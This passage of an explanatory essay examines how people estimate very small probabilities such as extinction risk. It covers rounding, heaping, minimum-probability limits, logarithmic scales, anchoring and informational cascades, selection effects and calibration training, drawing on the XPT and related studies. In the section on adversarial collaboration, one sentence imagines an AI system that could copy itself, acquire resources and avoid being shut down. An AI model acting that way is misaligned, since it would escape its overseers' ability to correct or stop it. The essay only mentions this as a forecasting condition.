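Rounding to seven bins makes the scores slightly but consistently worse. Rounding to a revised official scale from 2015, which also has seven terms, made them worse on 72% of the questions.

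Superforecasters lost much more. With two bins, their scores became more than 500% worse on average. This percentage makes the loss seem larger than it is, because a small change can be a huge percentage of an almost perfect score. If a forecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, the Brier loss is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the loss to 0.0625, which is 156 times as large. A few questions like this can dominate the average.

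Friedman and colleagues also calculated how many bins each person needed for rounding to cause no detectable loss of accuracy. People with better scores needed more bins, as did those who answered more questions and revised their forecasts more often. An hour of randomly assigned training in probability had a modest effect of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Education, numeracy and thinking style made almost no difference once these other factors were accounted for. Part of the apparent benefit of experience is statistical, though, because a small loss is easier to detect in someone who has made hundreds of forecasts.

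These results are good evidence that forecasters can tell 60% from 70%, but they are much weaker evidence about probabilities below 1%. The lowest term on the 2015 scale, "remote", covers 1% to 5%, and Friedman and colleagues also put forecasts of 0% into this bin. Replacing all of these forecasts with a single value of around 3% did not reduce accuracy overall, which suggests that the forecasters as a group gained nothing from distinguishing between 1% and 4%. The replacement made many of the forecasts more accurate, because people who gave extreme probabilities were often overconfident.

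Finer distinctions could still be valuable at the bottom of the scale, but this dataset was badly suited to showing it. Such distinctions barely change the Brier score, and 288 questions are too few to test them. Even if every question had been about an event with a 0.1% chance, there would have been a 75% chance that none of the events happened.

People also made these forecasts only 72 days, on average, before the answer was known, and precision helped less when they forecast more than 83 days ahead. An estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 covers more than 70 years.

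Rounding also could not reveal the effect that FRI found, because Friedman and colleagues rounded each number after the forecaster had chosen it. They could not tell whether the forecaster would have chosen a different number if the question had asked for odds.

### Round numbers, zeros and fifty-fifty

Forecasters also round their own answers. The forecasts in Friedman and colleagues' data clustered at multiples of five percentage points, a pattern called heaping, although people made finer distinctions near zero. About half of the median participant's forecasts were not multiples of ten.

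Rounding distorts probabilities much more at the bottom of the scale than in the middle. Someone who rounds 52% to 50% lowers the probability by only about a twenty-fifth. Rounding 3% to 5% raises it by two-thirds, and rounding 2% to 0% implies that the event is impossible.

Some XPT participants gave a probability of exactly 0 for extinction by 2100. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) counted 5 out of 157 for extinction from any cause, 7 out of 163 for AI and 10 out of 161 for nuclear war. They may have meant "too small to bother with", but a recorded 0 doesn't distinguish between 1 in a million and 1 in a trillion. A forecast of 0% can also be badly wrong. Friedman and colleagues' data contain several for events that then happened.

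Heaping can make a group's median look more certain than it is. If 80 out of 101 people answer 1%, the median will stay at 1% in almost any similar sample, and its confidence interval will be very narrow. If 50 people answer 1% and 51 answer 5%, the median is 5%, but it drops to 1% if one person switches from 5% to 1%. A reader of FRI's announcement was surprised by how narrow the intervals for total extinction risk were, with upper ends only two to five times the lower ends. Another commenter explained that these intervals show the uncertainty in the median answer of each kind of forecaster, not how unsure the forecasters are, and that rounding probably makes them narrower.

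A 50% answer is also ambiguous because "fifty-fifty" can mean that the speaker has no idea. If 90 people put a disaster at 0.1% and 10 others say 50% because they don't know, the average is 5.1%, almost all of it from people who didn't mean to give an estimate. The median is still 0.1%. A survey can reduce this problem by letting people say that they don't know, or by asking those who answer 50% what they meant.

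People can also use lower numbers to express ignorance. titotal imagines asking a friend for the probability that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's answer is about 700 times too high. The friend mistakenly treats not knowing the exact probability as a reason to think it can't be very small. titotal also can't give an exact probability that Vladimir Putin will slip on a banana peel and die next year, but is right to be confident that it is far below 5%.

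titotal found a similar argument in a discussion of asteroid defence. A technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also direct one towards it. The writer of that discussion considered it overconfident to put the chance of such misuse below 1 in 10,000 this century. titotal thinks a lower figure is easy to defend. Very few people want to kill billions, a deflection mission would need the cooperation of dozens or hundreds of people, and hitting the Earth is much harder than missing it. One can dispute these reasons, but they are at least reasons about asteroids. A general dislike of small numbers would give the same answer for any disaster.

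### Twenty risks and a 1% minimum

Sometimes a forecaster can't give a probability below 1%. Prices on Kalshi start at 1 cent, and the official intelligence scale starts at 1%. When someone adds up the answers to many questions about rare events, the overestimates add up too. The difference may seem harmless for a single question, since both 1% and 0.01% suggest that the event probably won't happen.

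Suppose a government lists twenty independent disasters, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this year. The probability of at least one is

1 − 0.9999²⁰ = 0.2%

If the government's form accepts nothing below 1%, the officials have to enter 1% for each disaster, and the calculation becomes

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

The total is then about 90 times too high, even though every entry is the lowest the form allows. A longer list makes the total look even worse.

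| Number of disasters | True chance of at least one | Chance with a 1% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |

The total now depends mainly on how finely the list divides the dangers. Replacing "pandemic" with five kinds of pandemic adds about four percentage points, even if the danger is unchanged. This would happen even to forecasters without the psychological tendency to give higher totals when a question lists the parts separately.

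A minimum also understates the share of the total risk that comes from large risks. If one of the twenty disasters has a 5% chance and the other nineteen have 0.01% each, the large one accounts for 96% of the sum. With a 1% minimum, it accounts for only 21%. Officials who divided a safety budget in proportion to the entries would spend about 79% of it on the other nineteen, which make up only about 4% of the actual risk.

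Rounding down instead of up leads to the opposite mistake. On a form that accepts only whole percentages, including zero, an official who thinks a risk is 0.01% will probably enter 0. The total for all twenty disasters is then also 0, which gives the government no reason to prepare for any of them.

If a platform's minimum can't be changed, there are two ways to express a smaller probability. The question can cover a longer period, since a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1% over a century. It can also be split into stages. A forecaster who gives a war a 1% chance, and a 1% chance that such a war would kill most of humanity, has expressed a probability of 1 in 10,000. Splitting can introduce errors of its own, as the forecast of Trump's nomination showed, and the minimum still applies to each stage. If each stage has a 0.5% chance, entering 1% for both makes the combined probability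 four times too high.

### Are very small numbers falsely precise?

The obvious remedy is to let people enter any probability. The objection is that an estimate such as 0.0043% suggests knowledge nobody has, and that readers will trust it more than they should.

This objection is much older than extinction forecasting. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for some matters there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatsoever". In 2011, President Obama's advisers estimated the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at between 35% and 95%. Obama wondered whether such numbers "disguised uncertainty" instead of providing useful information.

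Friedman and colleagues reply that researchers can measure how finely people judge probabilities, and that their forecasters' estimates became less accurate when rounded to a coarser scale. Vague language can also be misunderstood. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this as encouragement, but the general who wrote it had meant "not too good".

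Giving numbers can also start a useful argument. When Obama asked why the figures for bin Laden differed so much, Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, explained that his 60% was lower than a colleague's 95% because he remembered the agency's mistakes about Iraqi weapons. The CIA's original phrase, "a strong possibility", fit both views, so it had hidden the disagreement.

All of this supports numbers between about 5% and 95%, but it can't support a distinction between 0.001% and 0.0001%, because the forecasters' record doesn't extend to probabilities that small. titotal thinks estimates of extinction are so uncertain that they are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania can rule out both ten thousand and 20 billion, which limits how wrong even an ignorant guess can be. A guess about extinction by bioterrorism has no such natural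 limits. The public's two answers in FRI's survey show how much such guesses can vary.

An estimate of 1 in 10,000 need not be precise. It has one significant digit, and a person who gives it may only mean that the risk is nearer to 1 in 10,000 than to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. If 0.0043% is too precise, the problem is the digits 43, since the zeros before them only show roughly how large the risk is. Replacing it with 1% removes those digits but makes the estimate more than 200 times as high. Rounding it to 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 25,000 also removes them and hardly changes the estimate.

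Whether a factor of ten matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 million a year and would prevent a disaster that kills a million people.

| Yearly probability of the disaster | Expected deaths prevented per year | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | $1 million |
| 0.001% | 10 | $10 million |
| 0.0001% | 1 | $100 million |

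A government that will pay up to $5 million to prevent one death should adopt the measure at 0.01% and reject it at 0.001%. Mistaking 0.001% for 0.01% would therefore change its decision. Mistaking 0.01% for 1% wouldn't, though it might divert money from something better. No plausible decision depends on the difference between 0.0043% and 0.0045%. There is thus a strong case for scales that distinguish factors of ten, but a weak one for extra digits. Even the strong case assumes that forecasters can judge those factors at least roughly. If they can't, their figures don't help the government, and it should look for measures that are worth their cost across the whole range of plausible probabilities.

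A logarithmic scale records factors of ten without extra digits. *The Improbability Scale* (2005) proposes the value −log₁₀(p) for public use, which for very small probabilities is the same as log-odds with the sign reversed. A 1 in 1,000 chance scores 3, being dealt a royal flush in five cards scores 5.8, and winning the Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. The public's two median estimates for extinction become 1.3 and 7.2. Rounding to the nearest whole number on this scale changes the probability by a factor of at most 3.2, however small the probability is.

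The choice between percentages and logarithms also affects whether forecasters seem to agree. At the start of the XPT, the superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. In percentage points, the gap halved, from 5.5 to 2.6. On the Improbability Scale, it shrank by only a sixth, from 1.08 to 0.90, because the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger said that anyone who cares about ratios will see little convergence. Karger also doubted that the change was statistically significant, since the participants had influenced one another.

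A logarithmic scale would make small probabilities easier to express, but it wouldn't give people new knowledge, and a familiar range such as 0 to 10 could also bias their answers. An undecided person may well choose 5, which means 1 in 100,000. Researchers can test different scales on risks with known frequencies, such as the chance of being killed by lightning or a falling fridge. FRI had begun a large experiment of this kind by September 2024. Karger said that some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others among the first few hundred participants, but he did not yet know whether the result would last.

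## Do published estimates pull later ones towards them?

Most people who estimate the chance of human extinction have already seen someone else's figure. Learning from it can be sensible, but experiments on anchoring show that even an almost uninformative number can shift people's answers. Anchoring is harder to establish in published extinction estimates, because similar figures can also come from shared evidence or a preference for round numbers.

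### What anchoring experiments show

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The number was irrelevant, but the median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

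People can also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same numbers in the opposite order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. Someone who starts from a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war could make the same mistake and greatly underestimate the risk over a century, which is 63%.

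Anchoring has replicated well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 effects, including anchoring, on 6,344 people in 36 samples. People who read that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet guessed 11,800 feet on average, while those who read that it is lower than 45,500 feet guessed 34,500. Its actual height is about 29,000 feet. Both statements were true, so they gave some information, but hardly enough to justify a threefold difference.

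A meta-analysis in *Management Science*, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, found a large effect that remained after corrections for publication bias. Its preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, estimated the effect at 0.82 standard deviations from 2,603 measurements. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was random, so the wheel is a poor guide to how strong anchoring usually is. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, found that anchors had more influence when they were more extreme or more informative, and less influence on people who felt they knew the subject. A philosopher's considered estimate of extinction risk should therefore influence people more than a wheel does, especially if they know little about the subject.

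An earlier estimate can make a later one more accurate. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode, Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then heard that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000 and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. The answer is around 1 in 50,000. Karger acknowledged that one person's success proves little. The lightning figure was real evidence about a similar risk, whereas an earlier guess about extinction is useful only if its author knew something the reader doesn't.

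### How one estimate becomes five

An anchoring cascade can make several experts seem to agree independently when they have borrowed the same figure. In a hypothetical case from titotal, a prominent thinker's estimate of 5% becomes the moderate position this way. If the thinker had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose the first author publishes an estimate of 10%, and four later authors each privately believe 0.1%. Each later author publishes the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between their own belief and the average of the estimates already published. The second author therefore publishes 1% (10⁻²), which is halfway between 10% (10⁻¹) and 0.1% (10⁻³).

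| Author | Private belief | Average already published | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | none | 10% |
| Second | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| Third | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.56% |
| Fourth | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.42% |
| Fifth | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.35% |

The average of the five published figures, again taken in powers of ten, is about 1%, which is ten times what four of the five authors believe. If all five had published their private beliefs, the average would have been 0.25%. Taking the median doesn't solve the problem, because the median of the published figures is 0.56%, compared with 0.1% for the private beliefs.

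The result depends heavily on the first published estimate. If the first author had said 0.001% instead of 10%, the same four people would have brought the average to about 0.01%, roughly a hundredth of the other result. More authors dilute the first figure, but slowly. After 100 authors, 99 of whom privately believe 0.1%, the published average is about 0.17%, compared with 0.105% if they had reported independently.

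Real authors don't follow such a simple rule, and some react against a figure they think is absurd. But the authors in the example could all be diligent and honest. Each gives half the weight to their own judgement, which many people would consider a fair compromise with the existing literature.

### When following others is rational

Economists describe a related process that involves no psychological mistake. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who face the same choice one after another. Each person has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind those choices.

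Suppose officials in many countries must decide in turn whether a technology is dangerous. Before any tests, danger and safety are equally likely, and each official has a private test that is right 70% of the time. The first official follows their test. The second follows their own test if it agrees with the first official's choice, and otherwise flips a coin. If both say "dangerous", a third official whose test result is "safe" should still say "dangerous", because the two earlier choices together outweigh one test. Every later official is in the same position and should also ignore their own test.

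In this example, the officials eventually settle on the wrong answer about 25% of the time. An official working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so hundreds of tests lower the error rate by only about five percentage points. A majority vote based on 100 private tests would almost never be wrong. Deferring is the best choice for each official, but it hides that official's evidence from everyone else.

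A cascade of this kind forms easily when people announce only yes or no, but probabilities reveal more about what they privately believe. If the second author in the earlier example publishes 1%, and readers know that this is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale between 10% and the author's private belief, they can work out that the private belief was 0.1%. But authors rarely say how much earlier estimates influenced their own, so readers can't do this calculation and may count the same evidence several times.

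### Crowds whose members see each other's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy, and had them answer each question five times. Some students saw other people's answers between rounds. Those students' estimates moved closer together and their confidence rose, but the group's collective estimate did not become reliably more accurate.

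The narrower range is a problem for anyone who treats the spread of opinion as a measure of uncertainty, because the true value can lie near the edge of the range or outside it. Karger similarly warned Rodriguez about the XPT, saying that the true risk need not lie between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'.

Other experiments have found that social influence can improve estimates. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports experiments with more than a thousand people in online networks. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group average became more accurate, because people with worse initial estimates tended to revise them more. But when one person was connected to everyone else, the group's estimates moved towards that person's, whether or not this brought them closer to the truth.

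The literature on extinction looks more like the second kind of network, since one table in one book reaches most people who write on the subject. The first kind also worked because less accurate people were more willing to change their minds. That is plausible for questions about borders, where people often know they are guessing, but it may not hold for extinction, where nobody has had feedback and confidence may have little to do with accuracy.

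### Fifty-fifty, 19% and one in six

Published estimates of humanity's prospects go back several decades. Aird (2020) collected many of them in a public database, including those from the philosophers John Leslie, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, the astronomer Martin Rees, participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, and users of the forecasting platform Metaculus. The database also converts the overall estimates to a common 100-year period, on the assumption that the risk stays constant.

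| Source | What the estimate covers | Original figure | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Extinction within five centuries | 30% or more | 7% |
| Rees, 2003 | Present civilisation fails to survive this century | 50% or more | 51% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction before 2100 | 19% (median) | 20% |
| Metaculus users, 2019 | No humans alive in 2100 | 1% (median) | 1.25% |
| MacAskill, 2019–20 | Existential catastrophe this century | 1% | 1.25% |
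| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 1 in 6 | 17% |

These figures don't all describe the same event. Rees was writing about the survival of civilisation, which could collapse without everyone dying. Ord's "existential catastrophe" means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes permanent collapse or dystopia as well as extinction.

With two more estimates that Aird converted, the average estimate over a century is 18% and the median is nearly the same. Both are close to Ord's figure and the conference's, but this isn't a consensus, because the individual estimates range from 1.25% to 51%, a factor of about 40. If Rees's 50% raised later estimates, it didn't raise all of them by much.

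The estimates for AI look more alike. The conference's median estimate for extinction caused by superintelligent AI was 5%. A 2017 survey of AI researchers also gave 5%, for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction. The AI researcher Rohin Shah gave about 5% for one kind of AI catastrophe, and Ord gave 10% for unaligned AI. Paul Christiano, also a researcher, said that a failure to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, then added "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number". Aird warns that many of these people had probably seen one another's estimates and talked at length. But people who had never met would also be likely to choose 5% or 10% if they knew only that the risk seemed small but serious.

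People now call such figures "P(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Ord's figure for AI was also 10%, but for a century. A risk of 10% every decade would add up to 65% over a century, so two people can appear to agree on "10%" when one thinks the danger is several times as great.

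Harford doubts that swapping these numbers is a good way to start a conversation about AI, and notes that people also make predictions as small talk or to get attention. If someone says 10% to show which side they are on, they may not believe the figure, and it may resemble other people's for reasons other than anchoring.

### Which estimates were borrowed?

The clearest evidence of influence comes from people who describe it themselves. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, also from 2020, Aird reports moving "quite significantly" towards Ord's views just from learning what they were, because Ord had thought about the subject for much longer. Ord's longer study is a reason to defer to him, so the shift isn't evidence of a bias. The post doesn't give Aird's estimates before and after, so it doesn't show how large the effect was.

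In his book, Ord asks readers not to take the numbers as completely objective or precise. He says they should show the right order of magnitude, but each could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird thought even this might be too confident. Readers can easily miss these caveats when people quote only "1 in 6".

Karger described another case from the XPT. An expert explained that their forecasts were based on Ord's book, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. The two argued back and forth without progress. Ord's figures therefore influenced at least one expert's forecasts, but they did not persuade the superforecaster.

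Borrowing doesn't always make estimates similar. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, built a model of the damage nuclear war would do to humanity's future. Its inputs included another author's estimate of how likely such a war was and a survey of 31 researchers, of whom seven replied, including Denkenberger himself. The model gave a yearly loss of about 0.29% of humanity's potential. Anders Sandberg adapted the same model and got about 0.051%, nearly six times lower. Because they share a model, the two results are far less independent than two people's separate guesses of 10% might be, even though they look less alike.

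In a direct response to Ord, James Fodor put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, which is 1/200 of Ord's 10%. Ord's estimate clearly prompted Fodor's, but any pull was weak compared with their disagreement. Fodor might have given an even lower number if he hadn't read Ord, but we can't tell from the published record.

### Months of argument, little movement

In the XPT, the gap between the medians for AI-caused extinction by 2100 narrowed only from twelvefold to eightfold, even though months of debate and rewards for persuasion should have helped estimates converge. Karger called persuasion "largely a wash".

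The superforecasters' median fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if seeing the experts' much higher figures had pulled the superforecasters towards them. The experts' median halved, but Karger couldn't tell whether persuasion or news about growing attention to AI safety caused this.

In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, participants offered practical reasons for the lack of movement in estimates. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded from memory. Most teammates were anonymous and wrote hasty notes. Another participant wanted live calls instead of comment threads. A third commenter suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

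Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they face little risk of being proved wrong. In support of this, they found that people who were very worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These people also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk, so they may have thought more people agreed with them than did.

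A smaller follow-up removed some of the practical obstacles. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI in April and May 2023. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1%, and the concerned group at about 25%. According to Karger, participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly converged. They also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 might settle the matter, but expected even the best one to close only about 1 percentage point of the gap.

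Much of their disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics' estimate for 2100 would rise from 0.1% to 1% if independent testers concluded that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they thought this had only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030.

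These results are good evidence against the idea that any number people see pulls their estimate towards it. They fit the finding that people who know a subject are less easily anchored. But they can't show where the participants' original views came from. An expert who had absorbed Ord's 10% two years earlier might defend a similar figure just as stubbornly as one who had worked it out alone.

### Why the most alarming estimate gets attention

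Selection can also make the best-known estimates too high, even if nobody copies earlier ones. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, because an option is more likely to come top if its estimate is too high. Likewise, a danger is more likely to top a list ranked by estimated risk if its estimate is too high.

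Suppose researchers assess 100 dangers, each with a true probability of 1 in 10,000. Their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, and about two-thirds of them are within a factor of ten of the truth. The highest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 3%, roughly 300 times too high. If they assess only ten dangers, the highest estimate will typically be about 0.3%. A newspaper that reports only the danger with the highest estimate will exaggerate it, even though the researchers don't tend to exaggerate overall.

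The selection effect favours dangers that people know little about, because estimates of them have larger errors. A guess about a new technology could easily be hundreds of times too high, but decades of astronomical evidence make an error that large unlikely for asteroids. The same selection happens among people assessing a single danger. In the XPT, one superforecaster gave 21.9% for AI-caused extinction by 2030, which would be more newsworthy than the median of 0.0001%.

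The first estimate to become famous is more likely to be a high one, because someone who concludes that a danger is negligible has less reason to write a book about it. A figure that became prominent partly because it was too high can then influence its readers' own estimates.

A reader can correct for selection by moving a surprising estimate towards what is typical for dangers of that kind. Suppose a typical danger has a probability of 0.01%, and the true risks vary as much, in powers of ten, as the errors in the estimates do. An estimate of 1% is then best corrected to 0.1%, which is halfway back on that scale. If the errors are small compared with the differences between the true risks, the estimate needs much less correction. For extinction risks, though, nobody knows what is typical, so the size of the correction is partly a guess.

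Selection can raise or lower estimates. Karger said that three superforecasters had declined to join the XPT because they thought the risks were negligible, which could have left a group more worried than superforecasters usually are. The most worried experts might have stayed away because they were too busy working on the risks, which would have lowered the experts' figure.

### Keeping estimates separate

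Warning people about anchoring may not be enough. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, which tracks attempts to repeat psychology experiments, lists two replications in which forewarning made no difference. However, the metastudy of 1,968 people found that a debiasing intervention reduced anchoring, but incentives had little or no effect. It seems safer to have people give their estimates before they see anyone else's.

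The XPT had everyone forecast alone first, which is why Karger could tell how far the medians had moved. When Metaculus ran a contest between professional forecasters and bots, it hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. If estimates stay hidden too long, people also lose useful information. Recording a private estimate first and sharing the others afterwards avoids most of that loss.

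Even private estimates may not be independent. If 100 people read *The Precipice* and then write down their answers separately, they may all have the same anchor. titotal recommends surveying people outside the usual circles, who are less likely to have read the same things. But they may also know less about the subject, which makes them easier to anchor on numbers in the survey.

Authors can help by publishing both their overall estimate and the estimate they would give if they ignored other people's opinions. Aird calls the second an "independent impression" and encourages people to share both. Shah described the 5% estimate for AI as an opinion from before updating on other people's views. In the chain of five authors, readers would then see that four privately believed 0.1%. Authors could also list their sources, so that readers could tell whether two estimates rest on the same survey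 or model.

An experiment could measure how much a famous estimate influences later ones. Researchers would recruit people who haven't read Ord's table, show it to a randomly chosen half of them, and then ask everyone for their own estimates. The difference between the two groups would show how much the table influenced the estimates, but not whether it made them more accurate. Researchers could test accuracy by repeating the experiment with published estimates of risks whose frequencies are known. They could also usefully include language models, whose training data may contain Ord's figures.

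## Do training, feedback and incentives improve very small probabilities?

An hour or two of training can make people better calibrated on ordinary probabilities. However, the main trials barely tested probabilities below 1%, and the benefit may not extend that far, because much of what people learn is to be less confident, which can make an estimate of a rare event's probability worse.

### How calibration training works

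In calibration training, people answer questions, say how confident they are, see how often they were right, and adjust. Someone who was right on 70 of the 100 answers they rated at 90% should say 70% the next time they feel that sure.

Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course that takes three to four hours. Trainees repeat these steps:

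1. They decide whether a statement is true, such as one about which of two planets is farther away, and give their confidence from 50% to 100%. For other questions, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, they give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer.
2. They imagine two ways to win $1,000. They can bet that their answer is right, or spin a wheel whose chance of winning equals their stated confidence. If they prefer the wheel, they are less sure than they said and should lower their confidence. If they prefer to bet on their answer, they should raise it.
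3. They assume that their answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and revise it.
4. They see the correct answers, compare their actual score with the score they expected, and adjust on the next test.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. Nearly all the improvement in calibration came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. After training, people improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others.

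The benefit of training can last for months. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, 15 of the trained people answered 500 general-knowledge questions, such as which of two cities is larger, three months to a year after their training. Some had seen these questions in training without being told the answers. The trained group was better calibrated than 12 untrained people. The untrained group claimed complete certainty on 22% of their answers and got 85% of those right, while the trained group claimed it on 10% and got 96% right.

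However, the trained group may have been lucky with the difficulty of the test. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so a group can look well calibrated just because the questions suit its usual level of confidence. When the questions became easier, the trained group's confidence rose only 30% as much as its accuracy, which was no better than the untrained group. Eight researchers and assistants who had studied overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, adjusted better to difficulty, but all eight were underconfident, apparently because they tried too hard to avoid overconfidence.

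Kelly and Mandel found a similar problem among 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a training course. The analysts' ranges were too narrow before the course and much better afterwards. But the analysts were already underconfident on true-or-false questions, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved on one kind of question were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had lowered the analysts' confidence without making them better at judging when to be confident.

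Training people to be less confident can make their estimates of rare events worse. Suppose a forecaster correctly puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, and is therefore 99.9% sure that it won't happen. If training teaches them never to be more than 99% sure, they will say 1%, which is ten times too high. The same drop in confidence would hardly matter if they had been 80% sure. The training would help someone who had said 1 in a million because they trusted a model too much, but a general habit of caution doesn't help people work out whether their estimate is too low.

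None of this research shows whether people can learn to tell 1% from 0.1%. A person who answered 99% on a two-choice question was implicitly giving the other choice 1%, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff plotted all answers from 90% to 99% as one group, and the only more extreme group was answers of 100%. Even after training, people were wrong on 4% of the answers they called certain, so the 0% they implicitly gave the other choice was still far too low.

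Some feedback may make people's answers coarser. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Feedback on calibration helped, again in a single step, but feedback on performance also led people to switch from two-digit probabilities, such as 0.27, to one-digit ones, such as 0.3. Rounding this way is sensible if the second digit is mostly noise, but it leaves people unable to express any probability between 0 and 10%.

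Shorter training can work too. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, gave business students less than half an hour of practice. In a tournament where 153 students each made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks, the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, also found that feedback on people's own performance reduced their overconfidence. However, people forecasting catastrophes don't get weekly results as football forecasters do.

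In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argue on theoretical grounds that a forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast should expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, even a reasonable forecaster should expect good calibration only if they think the events are independent.

Training forecasters to match observed frequencies could make their next forecasts worse when the events share a cause. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that 1,000 laboratories share a design flaw. With the flaw, each laboratory has a 10% chance of leaking a pathogen, and without it, none will leak. The forecaster should give each laboratory a 1% chance of a leak, so the expected number of leaks is 10. But the actual number will be either about 100 or zero, and the forecaster will seem poorly calibrated in both cases. Catastrophic risks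 often share causes in this way, and Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated might be misplaced.

### An hour of training in the Good Judgment Project

The best evidence about real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the superforecasters. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports four tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The project randomly assigned people to receive training or not, then posed 100 to 150 forecasting questions a year about events such as a Russian missile test or a no-fly zone over Syria.

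The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, update their estimates when evidence arrived, average independent estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. Later versions added advice on politics, such as finding out what the most powerful people want.

| Tournament | Average Brier score, untrained | Average Brier score, trained | Improvement |
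|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

(These scores use the doubled version of the Brier formula, which runs from 0 to 2. In the first year, a second kind of training based on imagining scenarios improved scores by 11%.)

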